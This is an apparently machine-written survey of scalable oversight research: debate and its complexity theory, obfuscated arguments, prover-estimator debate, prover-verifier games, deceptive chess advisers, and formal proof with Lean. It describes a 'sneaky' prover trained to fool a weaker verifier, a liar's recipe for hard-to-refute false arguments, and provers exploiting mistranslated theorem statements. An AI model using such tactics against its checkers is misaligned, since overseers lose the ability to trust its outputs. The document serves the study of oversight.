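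Random replies were useless in the mate in five, but random questions can work here because the proof first turns the game into arithmetic. A finished line scores 1 if White gives mate and 0 otherwise. "White wins after every reply" becomes a product, which is above zero only if every factor is. "Some White move wins" becomes a sum, which is above zero if any term is. The claim is then that one very large expression is not zero. This expression still has a value if the verifier replaces the codes for moves with arbitrary numbers, and in each round the prover has to state a polynomial that describes part of it. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier tests one point chosen at random from a million, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

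This is little help to a self-play system, because even an honest prover needs those sums and products over the entire tree, and AlphaZero has only good moves and estimates. The method also requires the rules in explicit form, which is easy for chess. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box, such as a person's opinion of an answer.

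A claimant who faces a challenger can convince the judge by making good moves, without presenting the whole proof. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through self-play to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They noted that AlphaZero already fits this description if the rules of Go act as the judge. A novice who can't evaluate a move by AlphaZero can watch two copies play on from it and count the score at the end.

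To study what debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time rule $H$ that answers yes or no. The mate in five has the form

$$\exists w_1\,\forall b_1\,\exists w_2\,\forall b_2\,\exists w_3\,\forall b_3\,\exists w_4\,\forall b_4\,\exists w_5:\ \text{White has given mate},$$

where $\exists w_1$ reads "there is a first move for White" and $\forall b_1$ reads "for every first reply by Black". Each extra statement in a debate adds one more such symbol, and the class of questions that the judge can settle grows accordingly:

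| What the judge $H$ receives | Form of the question $q$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | $H(q)$ | P |
| A proposed solution | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| A solution and one objection | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Polynomially many statements, taken in turns | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

The last row is their theorem. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The judge sees one short path through an exponentially large tree of possible arguments.

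Their example of counting primes shows that the question need not be about a game. Suppose a claimant says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. The claimant has to divide that total between the two halves of the range. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, and the challenger points to it. The claimant then divides that half in the same way, and after about 20 steps they are disputing whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge does no counting, but the challenger has to know which half is wrong every time.

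Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of an image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they chose with the search formula that AlphaGo Zero uses. The judge sided with the honest player for 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to, and any wrong answer by the judge counted as a win for it, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. The players couldn't lie about a pixel and could consult the judge network as often as they liked, so the result is only weak evidence about arguments in words.

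### Boards that grow

Irving and colleagues give Go with a limit on the number of turns as an example of a problem in PSPACE. The limit matters because games can be very long without one. Professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite a construction of artificial Go games that last more than $10^{47}$.

Without a limit, chess and Go are harder. A problem is EXPTIME-complete if a computer can solve it in exponential time and every other problem solvable in exponential time can be efficiently translated into it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete for chess on an $n \times n$ board. J. M. Robson proved the same in 1983 for Go with the basic ko rule, which forbids only the immediate recapture of a stone. So no polynomial-time method can solve every position on these boards.

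EXPTIME contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally expect it to be strictly larger. If they are right, no polynomial-time judge can decide every position of generalised chess through a debate of polynomial length, even between perfect players. Won positions can't all have short certificates either, because the problem would then be in NP, which lies inside PSPACE. The difficulty comes from the length of the games. If a version of the fifty-move rule ends the game after a polynomial number of moves without a capture or a pawn move, the whole game has polynomial length, because the captures and pawn moves run out. Chess on an $n \times n$ board is then in PSPACE.

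The theorems describe how the work grows as $n$ increases, so they do not apply to the ordinary 8×8 board. For any single board size, one finite table, however large, holds all the answers. Checkers on an $n \times n$ board is also EXPTIME-complete, yet Schaeffer's team solved the 8×8 game. The theorems also describe only the hardest positions on each board, and other positions can be much easier. For example, king and rook against king is easy on a board of any size.

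The judge can settle more questions under a rule that *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate since. In a long chess game, the challenger could ask separate copies for the result of a position and for the results after each move from it. If the claimant is lying, the answers must conflict somewhere. With cross-examination, debate can settle any problem in NEXP, a class that contains EXPTIME and therefore generalised chess. But the challenger still has to find the conflict, and the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

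### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters make mistakes, and two copies of the same system make the same ones. Irving and colleagues suggest using one network for both sides, since a much stronger claimant might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. This makes the two sides equally strong, but if the claim is that a ring of stones in Go is safe, and both players are KataGo, the challenger may never try the attack that refutes it.

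A cleverer challenger would not entirely solve the problem, because sometimes both sides know that a claim is false but neither can show where it fails. In Hex, for example, the strategy-stealing argument proves that the second player has no forced win, but it doesn't show which moves win for the first player. Suppose a claimant says that the second player can force a win, and offers to demonstrate this by playing second against any challenger. The challenger can refute the claim in play only by finding the first player's winning moves. On a large board, a strong claimant could easily win the game, and therefore the debate, despite being wrong.

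Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem and illustrate it with factoring. Suppose a 2,048-bit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no one knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none from $X$ upwards. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the liar splits that range in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. A judge who follows one branch to the end will almost certainly find a true statement there.

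In the factoring example, the honest debater can respond well by proving that the primality test works. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate. They were more concerned by what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. For every question they studied, they could construct a false argument with a hidden flaw that seemed impossible to distinguish from an honest one. To build such an argument, the liar picks a reasonable-sounding subclaim related to the answer they have to defend, with about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The liar argues for the answer from this subclaim, then repeats the step for the subclaim. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

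Long honest arguments looked much the same to the judge. Two honest argument trees had about 30 statements each, with less than half of each tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with a written proof that a randomised polynomial-time judge can check. Debate then loses most of the power implied by the PSPACE theorem.

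### Writing everything out, or estimating

In doubly efficient debate, the claimant must write out the complete argument, the challenger points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. For the mate in five, the claimant would list all of White's moves. The challenger doesn't need to be good at chess, because it can run a checking program over the list and report the first Black reply that White has failed to answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win such debates with polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, if the original computation takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps, and the number of human judgements does not depend on $T$.

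With this method, the judge does not have to read the proof, but somebody still has to write it, and for a mate in ten the list is already impractically long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems in general. A system may reach an answer by a short computation even when the version a person could judge is too long for it to produce. The debaters then have to choose which parts of the long version to explore, and hidden flaws become a problem again.

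Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the challenger be unsure. In their protocol, the challenger becomes an estimator who never has to locate the flaw:

1. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
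4. They repeat these steps on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if the prover hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error there is only 0.01. A dishonest prover who can't find the flaw therefore gains few points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average using a comparable amount of computation.

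Some honest arguments also lose, because the protocol requires an argument to be stable. Stability is defined by a number $\rho$ such that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, $\rho$ is 4 for the claim that most studies support it, however many studies there are. For a chain of $q$ steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is $q$. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

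A claim that White wins by force is about as unstable as an argument can be, since a single unanswered reply refutes it. If the prover repeatedly halves the set of lines in the mate in five, it takes 20 levels to reach a single line, with $\rho = 2$ at each level. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for $d$ levels, which is about one two-millionth here. The estimator's margin of error has to be smaller than that, and its work grows with the inverse square of the margin. Reading every line would take less work. The protocol is less suited to proofs of a win than to conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, such as a judgement that a position is generally favourable.

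### Learning to write for a weaker checker

A claimant can also learn to write solutions that a weaker reader can check alone. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with language models and grade-school maths problems. The prover was a large model and the verifier a small one, with about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. Training alternated between two phases:

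1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the current and earlier provers.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

In each round, the verifier trained on the sneaky prover's successful tricks from the round before, so the prover had to find new ones. Over the rounds, the prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

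The researchers then gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. A prover trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that became hard to follow and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging solutions from less optimised models. With the two-role training, the helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as they had been at the start, but its accuracy rose only half as much, to about 60% of problems correct, against 80% for the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

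The contractors' results are encouraging because no person took part in the training, so what the prover learned about writing for a small network carried over to human readers. But the same training also made the sneaky prover's mistakes subtler, and a pilot study with design flaws suggests that people missed more of them in later rounds. The method is also sensitive to the verifier's size. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust in later rounds.

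The two conditions from interactive proofs hold here only approximately. Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifier against several kinds of attack, but they say these were far from complete. Training KataGo against known attackers did not protect it from new ones, which is a reason for caution. The method also requires training problems with known answers. Endgame tablebases could supply these for chess, but most middlegame positions have no known result.

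The training improves the model's justification for its answer, but not its account of how it reached that answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a solution can be legible, or easy to check, without explaining how the model found it.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the successor to this work, makes that separation explicit. Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's final answer, and it loses reward for making a solution convincing when that answer is wrong. On a test of 1,024 maths problems, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% after translation, and 22.3% for a single model trained in the older way.

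The tax almost disappears in this comparison, but the older method may have done unusually badly, partly because Kim and Lee's version did not let the model reason before writing its proof. They used small models and ran no tests with people, so they have not shown that the translated solutions are easier for people to check. They call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker requirement than giving the reasoning that produced the answer.

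Other researchers have strengthened the verifier instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method by Amit and colleagues in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the model about every answer. The verifier has to resist being fooled by any possible prover, so the guarantee for any one answer does not depend on how training went. Training affects only how often the model convinces the verifier. This setup is closer to a chess program whose moves must pass a rule-based checker than to one that must persuade another network.

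### Advisers who may be lying

Chess is convenient for testing how well people judge advice from stronger players, because engines are already far stronger than any person and a game has a clear result. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed building friendly chess advisers, or oracles, designed to help the player win, and deceptive ones designed to make the player lose. The player gets one at random and knows the odds but not which kind it is. The oracles, the player and the opponent would be trained by self-play, and human players would take part afterwards.

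One goal was to measure when a player should stop listening to its oracle. If the trained player ignored the oracle whenever the chance of it being friendly was below 40%, that would be a worse result than a threshold of 20%, because advice would be useful in fewer cases. To test whether the advice made a difference, the player could choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested.

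Miller and colleagues expected even the friendly oracle to struggle. The best move can look bizarre to a person, as many moves in endgame tablebases do, so a friendly oracle might do better to suggest a slightly weaker move that looks sensible. A deceptive oracle can also repeat anything the friendly one says to prove its good intentions. But obviously bad advice gives the deceptive oracle away, and good advice given to win trust may leave the player with a position they can win without further help. Miller and colleagues also suggested letting both oracles debate in front of the player. Their paper is only a proposal, and they trained no oracles.

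*Deception Chess* reports a game that tried a version of this with human advisers. A player rated very roughly 800 to 900 faced a chess program whose rating the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. The player had three advisers rated about 1500 to 1600, one honest and two deceptive, and discussed the moves with them in a group chat for about two and a half hours. The player won. On those rough ratings, the Elo formula gives the player an expected score of about 0.09 without help, so the advice may well have made a difference.

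But the player thought there was a 70% chance that one of the two deceivers was the honest adviser. This deceiver had offered mostly good moves early on to build trust that it planned to betray later, but the program collapsed before the deceiver had the chance. At move 21, the honest adviser supported a queen move, and the deceiver argued against it with an invented worry that the queen might get trapped. The player took the deceiver's advice. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved the player from a serious mistake. Near the end, the player rejected the honest adviser's strong pawn move because it gave up material and looked suspicious.

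The player judged the moves instead of the people, avoided risky positions, and treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence for a move. This is a sensible way to use advice without knowing whom to trust, but here the advisers were only about 700 rating points stronger, and the player could mostly follow their ideas. An engine's advantage over a club player is much larger.

In the second game, a near-beginner had advisers rated around 1900 and lost. The player was correctly sure that one adviser was lying, but ran short of time and followed that adviser into the decisive mistake, despite the honest adviser's objections. The player also misunderstood some of the chess notation and didn't realise there were two liars. The organiser never arranged a third game. Even if the two games had been repeats of the same experiment, one win in two would be consistent with any true success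 rate from about 1% to 99%.

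## Formal mathematics played as a game

A mathematician whose adviser may be lying can ask for a proof in a formal language and have a computer check it, whereas a chess player with such an adviser has to weigh every suggestion. In a formal language, every statement has one exact meaning and every step must follow a fixed rule. The best-known example is Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and it soon spread to mathematics.

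Searching for a proof in Lean is much like playing chess. The rules fix which moves are legal and when the game is won, so a program can practise without a human judge. But unlike AlphaZero's win over a single opponent, a completed Lean proof certifies that the theorem follows from the axioms.

### A proof in three moves

This Lean proof shows that the square of an even number is even:

```lean
theorem square_even (n : Nat) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k) :
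    ∃ j, n * n = 2 * j := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  refine ⟨k * n, ?_⟩
  rw [hk, Nat.mul_assoc]
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They introduce a natural number $n$ and an assumption, named `h`, that $n$ is twice some number $k$. The claim is that $n \times n$ is twice some number $j$. The word `by` starts the game. The position consists of the known facts and the goals still to be proved. Each of the last three lines is a move, which Lean users call a tactic.

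| Move | Known facts afterwards | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $n$ is twice some number | $n \times n$ is twice some number |
| `obtain` | $n = 2k$ | $n \times n$ is twice some number |
| `refine` | $n = 2k$ | $n \times n = 2(kn)$ |
| `rw` | $n = 2k$ | Nothing |

The first move uses the assumption to obtain a number $k$ with $n = 2k$, and names this equation `hk`. The second move chooses $kn$ as the number $j$, and `?_` marks the equation still to be proved. The third move replaces $n$ with $2k$ everywhere, which gives $(2k)(2k) = 2(k(2k))$, and then regroups the left side using the rule $(ab)c = a(bc)$. The two sides are now identical, so no goals remain and the game is won.

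Only the second move takes thought. Proposing $k$ instead of $kn$ would also have been legal, but it would have left the goal $n \times n = 2k$, which is false when $n$ is 4 and $k$ is 2. Lean doesn't flag such a goal as unprovable, so a search algorithm has to detect this itself and backtrack.

These three moves cover all of the infinitely many even numbers. Other moves split a goal into several. Induction, for example, leaves two goals: prove the claim for 0, and prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Both need a proof, so the search treats such a position like an AND-node in a game, even though no opponent chooses between the branches.

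### AlphaProof

Networks were already writing Lean proofs before anyone applied AlphaZero's full method to the task. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes one that solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof followed in July 2024. DeepMind, by then Google DeepMind, published its method in *Nature* in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues. It works as follows:

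1. A version of Google's Gemini language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of original problems at about a million, from middle school to olympiad level, and the number of training problems at 80 million. They come without Lean proofs.
2. A second network learns from code and mathematical text, then from proofs that people have written in Lean. For each position, it suggests tactics and estimates how promising the position is.
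3. A tree search guided by these two outputs tries to prove each statement, or to prove that it is false.
4. Lean checks the result. Successful proofs and disproofs become training data for the network, and the next searches start from better suggestions.
5. If a problem is still too hard, a language model writes a large number of variants of it. The system then repeats steps 3 and 4 on the problem and its variants alone.

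For the theorem about even squares, the variants might include the same claim for cubes, the claim for multiples of three, and the converse, that a number with an even square is even. Some will be easier to prove than the original, and their proofs may contain a step needed to prove the original. The killall-Go solver described earlier similarly kept training its network on positions close to the ones it was trying to solve.

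*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview written before the *Nature* paper, gives AlphaProof's reward as 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. In the published method, every tactic subtracts one point, so the value output in effect estimates how many steps remain. If a goal splits into several, the method uses the estimate for the hardest one. This value is closer to the killall-Go solver's estimate of proof cost than to AlphaZero's value.

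At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) described this as silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Later systems passed this level. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for North American undergraduates.

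### A game without an opponent

Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof has a policy, a value and a tree search, and it learns from its own results. Unlike AlphaZero, which began with only the rules, it began with a large amount of human mathematics. It also has an unlimited number of possible moves, since a tactic can include any formula, as `refine` did above. The network has to generate the moves that the search considers, so the search can't find a proof if the network never generates its key step.

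The larger difference is that AlphaProof has no opponent, so strictly speaking it doesn't use self-play. Finding a proof is more like solving a Rubik's Cube than winning at chess. The lack of an opponent makes checking easier but training harder. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty. A fixed collection of theorems doesn't get harder as the system improves. Chess games also end with a result, while a failed search for a proof might mean that the statement is false or only that the search was too short. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements, so it could learn from some of the false ones, including mistranslations.

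In one common training method, a theorem's difficulty affects how much a model learns from it. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a language model that writes whole proofs at once and learns from whether Lean accepts them. The model makes a group of attempts at each theorem, and training weights each attempt by the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 32 attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so training reinforces each success with a weight of about 2.6 and discourages each failure with a weight of about 0.4. If all 32 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore trained only on problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts.

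As the model improves, it runs out of problems in that range. One remedy is to add a second player that makes new ones. In *STP: Self-play LLM Theorem Provers with Iterative Conjecturing and Proving* (2025), Dong and Ma gave a single language model two roles. As conjecturer, it reads a known theorem and writes a related statement. As prover, it tries to prove these conjectures and a set of existing problems, and Lean checks the attempts. The prover trains on its correct proofs. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover proved in only a minority of its attempts, so it has to produce harder ones as the prover improves.

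The Self-Play Theorem Prover proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems translated into Lean. The best earlier result, from a system that trained on its own successful proofs without making conjectures, was 13.2%. On a much harder set of Putnam problems, the Self-Play Theorem Prover solved 8 out of 644, so the method did not make it strong at mathematics by the standards of 2026. The gain on LeanWorkbook is still good evidence that new conjectures can help a system that has run out of problems at its own level.

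*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, which is closer to AlphaZero because it starts with only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and no human theorems or proofs. Its network proposes conjectures and guides a tree search for their proofs. It learns to propose conjectures that are provable but currently hard for it. Even a failed search usually proves some smaller facts, and Minimo trains on these as if they had been the goal.

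Over successive rounds, Minimo's conjectures became harder, and it also proved more of the theorems in two human-written test sets, one from a logic textbook and one from a game that teaches arithmetic proofs. Some of what it learned from its own conjectures therefore carried over to theorems that people cared about, although these were elementary. Difficulty alone is a poor guide to what is worth proving, because a pointless calculation can be as hard for a network as a useful lemma. People have chosen the axioms and test problems in this work, and the systems have no other standard for which theorems are important.

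### Prose first, Lean afterwards

Many of the strongest provers now combine Lean with informal reasoning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover, which mixes reasoning in ordinary language with pieces of Lean code. Aristotle, a system that reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad, combines a tree search over Lean proofs with a separate informal reasoning stage.

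OpenAI's 2026 results go further in this direction. A language model first writes a proof in prose, and the Lean version comes later, if at all. One example is a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the equations behind particle physics. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post critical of OpenAI's announcement, quotes it as saying that the models finished the prose proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October. Lean serves here more as a check on a finished proof than as the game in which the model finds one.

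One example is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains the underlying problem in terms of colouring a network of points. Each link between two points has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules are compatible, the problem is easy to solve by choosing a colour for one point and following the rules from there. With ten colours, a connected network takes at most ten attempts.

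But if 1% of the rules conflict with the rest, following them from point to point can spread errors everywhere. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring satisfies at least 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture also covers any percentages closer to 100 and 0. The "games" in its name come from another way to set up the problem, not from self-play.

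OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with a Lean version. The proof also implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. Moshkovitz had to ask another OpenAI model what one central component was supposed to achieve, and the model assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

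Moshkovitz also found a new idea in the proof, a strange recursive code unlike those specialists had been using, and thought that a more natural proof might exist. The Lean version gave experts a justification at once, but the paper was at first a poor way to teach them the argument. A proof can pass Lean's checks and still be hard to learn from, because Lean does not require motivation or a sensible order of ideas.

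The Unique Games proof was one of 372 groups of results that OpenAI published that day, from about 4,000 problems posed to the same unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours' worth of computation by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. This is what one would expect if Lean catches errors that a strong model misses in its own prose.

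The release contains very little about how the model found its proofs. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with shortened summaries of the model's attempts. A Lean proof can't supply the missing information, because it contains only the finished argument, not the failed attempts or whatever suggested the successful one.

### Proofs that persuade and are wrong

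Prose proofs written by people can fail too. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, and likewise for all higher powers of positive whole numbers. Newspapers around the world reported the result before a reviewer found a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) mentions a Lean version of the theorem that became known shortly before September 2026, more than thirty years after Wiles presented his proof.

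In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao describes a further danger in proofs by AI. People who are bad at mathematics usually write about it badly too, so bad writing warns the reader. Tao argues that AI has removed this warning, because language models sound convincing whether or not they are right. This is the same problem as the lying adviser, except that the model needn't intend to deceive. Tao thinks requiring formal proofs would in principle solve most of it.

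Lean's protection comes from its kernel, a small part of the program that plays the same role as the trusted core behind Hurd's chess tables. Tactics such as `rw` build a complete proof object from elementary steps, and the kernel checks this object against the axioms and rules of Lean's logic.

The kernel has to be sound, and Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, so a proof that passes them all is very secure. Lean's developers used this kind of check to confirm the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The checker also has to make sure the proof adds no axioms and doesn't use `sorry`, a keyword that lets a Lean user leave a gap to fill later.

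### Proving the wrong statement

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* overstates the case when it describes AlphaProof's outputs as completely free of hallucination. The description fits the steps in a proof, but the kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the intended one.

A single wrong symbol in the translation can make a formal statement trivial to prove. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version should read "there are numbers $p$ and $q$ such that $p$ is prime and $q$ is prime and $n = p + q$". Suppose the translator instead writes "if $p$ and $q$ are prime, then $n = p + q$" after "such that". The statement can then be proved for every $n$ by choosing 1 for both numbers. Since 1 is not prime, the "if" part is false, and logic counts the whole if-then sentence as true. Lean would accept this as a correct proof of the formal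 statement, but it would not show that $n$ is the sum of two primes.

A system trained to win will find such loopholes, because proving an accidentally easy statement earns the same reward as proving a hard one. This does little harm in training but could be serious in a published result. The remedy is for people to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof. For example, in Lean's public benchmark of hard problems, people review each new problem and a program verifies the solutions.

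Some formal statements take much more reading than others. One of OpenAI's October results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros in a certain strip. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for error. A statement about NP-hardness also has to define an efficient algorithm. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

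OpenAI asked five physicists to compare the Lean version of the Yang–Mills result with the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that in November they confirmed that the two corresponded. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof. This is a reasonable way to establish the theorem, because the physicists only had to understand what it states, while Lean checked the proof.

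### When the prose and the Lean proof differ

Even when a Lean proof establishes the right theorem, it may not confirm the prose proof that came with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The claim is that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$, the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. They asked an OpenAI model to translate the wrong proof into Lean, and it produced a valid proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

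They found such differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The company had announced in September 2026 that solutions can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. For another estimate, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a substantially different argument.

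None of this casts doubt on the theorem. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen judges that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But Lean has checked only one, so the paper still needs ordinary peer review. Errors in the paper would matter most to people who want to learn the method, since they will be reading it.

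Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving a text's ambiguities is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the theorems about chess on an $n \times n$ board, their argument concerns the hardest cases. People can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version lemma by lemma, and Bastounis and colleagues found the mismatches this way, with some help from an OpenAI model.

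## Reading concepts and plans out of the network

A causal account of how the system found a proof has to come from inside the system, because neither a Lean proof nor a proof tree for a game records this. In a self-play system, much of that account lies in the network's many layers of numbers. Researchers look for familiar chess concepts in these numbers, and they change some of the numbers to see whether the network then prefers a different move.

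### Training a probe

A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen concept from a network's internal activity. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network and defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. For example, "the player to move has both bishops" is 1 if true and 0 if false. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation and wrote 116 more.

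If $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer produces for a position, the probe's estimate of the concept is

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b.$$

The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability. Training leaves the network alone and chooses the probe's weights to minimise

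$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g(\mathbf{z}_n)-c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

over up to 100,000 positions from human games. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. The remaining weights form a concept vector, a direction in the network's activity that stands for the concept.

The score for a numerical concept is $r^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors on new positions with those from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1. Suppose the true values in three positions are 1, 2 and 6, and the probe gives 1.5, 2.5 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 1.5. The squared errors from guessing the average, 3, add up to 14, so $r^2$ is $1 - 1.5/14 \approx 0.89$.

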